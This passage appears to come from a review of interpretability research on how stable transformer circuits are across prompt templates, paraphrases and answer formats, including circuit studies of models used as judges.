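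These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wu and colleagues counted shared connections instead of shared heads. Two circuits can share all their heads but no connections, for example if one connects head A to C and B to D, and the other connects A to D and B to C. The search method also affects which circuits are found. *Query Circuits* (2025) shows a prompt for which the standard method finds no small circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, although circuits found on paraphrases of the prompt do reproduce it. Two different circuits may therefore each account for the same behaviour. But search noise alone is unlikely to explain Wu and colleagues' two groups, because circuits within each group were similar.

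Other studies found more stable circuits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes work by Nainani and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-2 still used its circuit for supplying the name when the prompts changed, but with additional input connections. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines five larger models that grade texts. One of them, Gemma-3-12B, rated the similarity of two matching sentences as 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

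Feldhus and colleagues traced such inconsistencies to the last steps of the computation. The circuits for ratings and for yes-or-no answers shared a core in the middle and late layers, then split into a separate branch for each format. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two grading tasks shared about half or more of their components. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the circuits about as little as switching to the other half of the data did, but renaming the prompt's field labels changed them noticeably more. Wu and colleagues' templates had a much stronger effect on circuits, perhaps because they altered the sentence that the model had to process.
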